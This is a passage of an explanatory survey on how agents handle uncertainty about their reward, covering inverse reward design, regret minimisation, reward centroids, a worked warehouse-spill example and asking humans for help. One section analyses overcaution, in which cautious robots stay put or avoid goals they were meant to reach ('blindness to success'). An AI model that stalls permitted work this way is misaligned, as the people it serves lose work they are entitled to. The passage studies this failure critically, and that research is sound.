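A designer can also ask the agent what it would do in situations chosen to reveal its reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compared this to a driving test and looked for the fewest questions that would establish whether an agent's behaviour fits a person's values. They tried such tests in gridworlds and a driving simulation, and proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

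The example with a goal worth 10 points and an uncertain step cost shows how this is possible. If the true cost is 1 point per step, the trip is worth making when it takes fewer than 10 steps. The designer can ask the agent whether it would make a trip of 9 steps and whether it would make one of 11. If it would make only the shorter trip, its step cost is between 0.91 and 1.11 points. It will then make the right choice on a grid of any size, because it can differ from the person only at a distance of exactly 10, where going and staying are worth the same.

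The two questions are enough only because the reward has one unknown number and the agent's answers match what it would do. Larian and colleagues describe this kind of testing as complementing their work on teaching.

### Inverse reward design

If several rewards still fit after the checks, the agent can consider all of them when it plans. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this approach for rewards that an engineer writes by hand. The engineer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well in the environments the engineer has in mind. The agent should therefore treat the written reward, called the *proxy*, as evidence about what the engineer wants, and interpret it in light of those environments.

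They assume that an engineer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature that a robot following the proxy would collect in training, and β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential term over every proxy the engineer could have written, which is usually too large to calculate. One approximation is to treat the proxy as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and then run ordinary IRL.

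In the Lavaland test problem, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map has dirt and grass but no lava, so the engineer doesn't think to penalise lava. The robot would cross no lava in training under any proxy. Changing the weight on lava therefore changes neither φ̃ nor Z(w), and seeing the proxy leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged. A robot that took the proxy literally would act as if lava carried no penalty, and could drive over it.

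To plan cautiously, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and picks the route that maximises

Σ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s)

where the sum is over the states on the route. Each state gets the lowest score that any sampled reward gives it. Maximising the average score instead would amount to planning with a single average reward, which discards the information about uncertainty.

This rule needs a zero point. Adding the same amount to every option's score normally doesn't change the robot's choice, but here it can, because the amount varies between sampled rewards. If the robot measures every option against one action, that action always scores zero, and the robot will choose another action only if that action scores better under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points, and the average behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the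 best choice to depend on the situation.

On test maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. When two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, so that one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass, the robot headed for the square that both identified as the target.

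A harder version had no feature for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The engineer's proxy reward was fitted to readings from dirt, grass and the target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because the sampled rewards gave different values to lava's unfamiliar readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the reward depended only on the labels.

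### Minimising the worst regret

Inverse reward design needs a prior over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume only that the true reward is among the feasible rewards. Most existing methods pick one of these more or less arbitrarily and then act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option x that solves

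min over x of (max over feasible r of L(r, x))

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if the true reward is r. If x is a policy for a new environment, L is the regret there. The solution also gives the size of the largest possible loss, so the designer can tell whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

The rewards have to lie within some fixed range, since the largest regret could otherwise be infinite. Even then, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is generally too hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating how much a person prefers one given policy to another. It finds the largest difference in return between the two policies, M, and the smallest, m, across all feasible rewards. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. They prove that the data and computation required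 grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies all the evidence by some margin.

In one experiment, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could still lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.20, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have given an error of up to 1.64.

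The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The method is useful here mainly because it shows how much the data leave uncertain. Picking a single feasible reward would have given a definite answer with no sign that it was unreliable.

### Averaging the feasible rewards

A second paper by Lazzati and Metelli (2025), *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argues that the worst-case rule can be too conservative, and instead minimises the average regret over the feasible rewards. This is much easier because the best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. The average return equals the return under the average reward, so the agent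 can plan with that one reward, called the *centroid*.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Equal weight for all rewards with values between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but it makes some policies more likely to be demonstrated than others. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the returns that a reward leads to, which makes every policy equally likely. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator who can reach every state, the centroid is then, up to scale,

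R(s, a) = log π(a|s)

This follows from Cao and colleagues' formula for the feasible rewards. The unknown numbers v(s) in that formula have the same limits above and below zero, so they average to zero and only the logarithm is left. If the demonstrator is perfect and never acts at random, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for any other action there. A learner can estimate both versions of the centroid from demonstrations alone, without a model of the environment.

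But the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is the same reward that failed when the electrician swapped the buttons, and Lazzati and Metelli saw the same behaviour in their experiments. In a 10-by-10 grid, the demonstrator walked right for a few squares and stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the effect of every arrow action. The agent tended to repeat the demonstrated actions, although "right" now moved it left.

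Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already found that this reward could lead to errors in new environments, but argue that it minimises average regret when the learner knows nothing else. That is correct for the weights they chose, but a designer who can take the weights from earlier tasks, as Schwarzer and colleagues do, knows more. Lazzati and Metelli's method also works only in environments small enough to list every state.

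### The three rules on one spill

Suppose the warehouse robot finds an unfamiliar spill on its way to the dock. Reaching the dock earns 10 points, with no discounting. Crossing the spill loses 2 points if it is water and 30 if it is acid. A detour loses 5 points for the extra time. The robot can also stay put, or give up 1 point to ask a worker what the spill is and then take the better route.

| Option | Return if water | Return if acid | Largest regret | Average return if 90% of spills are water |
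|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 8 | −20 | 25 | 5.2 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Ask first | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6.7 |

If the robot can't ask, a worst-case rule chooses the detour, and the average rule drives through. Driving through is slightly better on average, but it scores 25 points lower than the detour whenever the spill is acid. If the two kinds of spill were equally likely, driving through would return −6 on average, and the average rule would also choose the detour. Wrong probabilities can therefore change the average rule's choice but not the worst-case rule's, which depends only on the list of possibilities.

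Asking gives the highest average return and the smallest worst-case regret. If asking deducted no points and the answer were always correct, the robot would average 7.7 points, so the question is worth up to 2.5 points. A robot that only maximizes its lowest possible return would still take the detour, because the detour guarantees 5 points and asking guarantees 4.

### When caution prevents useful work

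A robot that maximises its worst-case return will stop at every unfamiliar spill if a shelf blocks the detour and nobody is there to ask, even though nine in ten of these spills are water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this objection, and note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls the problem "blindness to success". In Liampas's gridworld tests, cautious robots sometimes stayed near the start instead of going to their goal. Liampas adds that a strong enough penalty for uncertainty could make a robot prefer a harmful action whose reward is certain.

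Minimising regret is a partial answer, because regret also includes missed opportunities. Suppose the detour is still blocked but the acid's penalty is only 12. Driving through then returns 8 or −2, while staying put returns 0. A robot that maximises its worst-case return stays put, but one that minimises its worst-case regret drives through, because the regret is at most 2 for driving through and could be 8 for staying put. With the original penalty of 30, the robot stays put under both rules.

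A more serious objection is that the true reward may not be among those the robot considers. Suppose the detour crosses fresh paint, the damage subtracts 20 points, and none of the candidate rewards includes a term for paint. The detour scores 5 points under all of them, so the robot is certain of its value and takes it, but the true score is −15. Asking about the spill would reveal nothing about the paint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent what the engineer wants.

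The designer can respond by considering a wider range of rewards, based on raw sensor readings instead of named objects, as in the harder version of Lavaland. This makes the robot more likely to detect something unfamiliar about the paint. It also gives the robot more possible dangers to avoid, so it is more likely to do nothing useful.

### Asking for help during deployment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using an uncertain reward well would depend mainly on asking the engineer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this by showing the engineer a few candidate rewards, chosen to make the answer as informative as possible. The engineer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the engineer write a separate reward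 for each environment. Their method then infers a common reward that would explain them all.

Liampas instead has the robot ask questions about the environments it meets in use. The robot collects a batch of these environments, asks the same question about each, updates its beliefs and continues to the next batch. It plans cautiously until it is sure of the reward. In 12-by-12 gridworlds, questions about a single environment led to nearly optimal behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. Spreading the questions over several environments identified it after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when each new batch also introduced features that the robot had never seen.

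While the robot in this test was unsure of the reward, its cautious routes were safer but earned much less than those of a robot that ignored the uncertainty. The gap in earnings closed abruptly once the answers had resolved the uncertainty.

Liampas's method still takes people's time because, although it uses one question for a whole batch of environments, the person has to answer it separately for each one. When Liampas asked for a single answer per batch, the robot's beliefs failed to settle on any reward. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward. Real people would find it hard to judge a reward from a list of weights, so Liampas suggests showing them the routes that each reward leads to.

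A designer can save some of this time by having the robot ask only when the answer might change what it does. If the detour past the spill lost the robot 1 point instead of 5, it would be the best route whether the spill was water or acid, so the robot would not need to ask. This only works if the robot recognises that it is uncertain. In the hardest Lavaland test, a robot whose classifier had labelled a square of lava as the target would not have recognised any uncertainty about that square, so it would not have asked.
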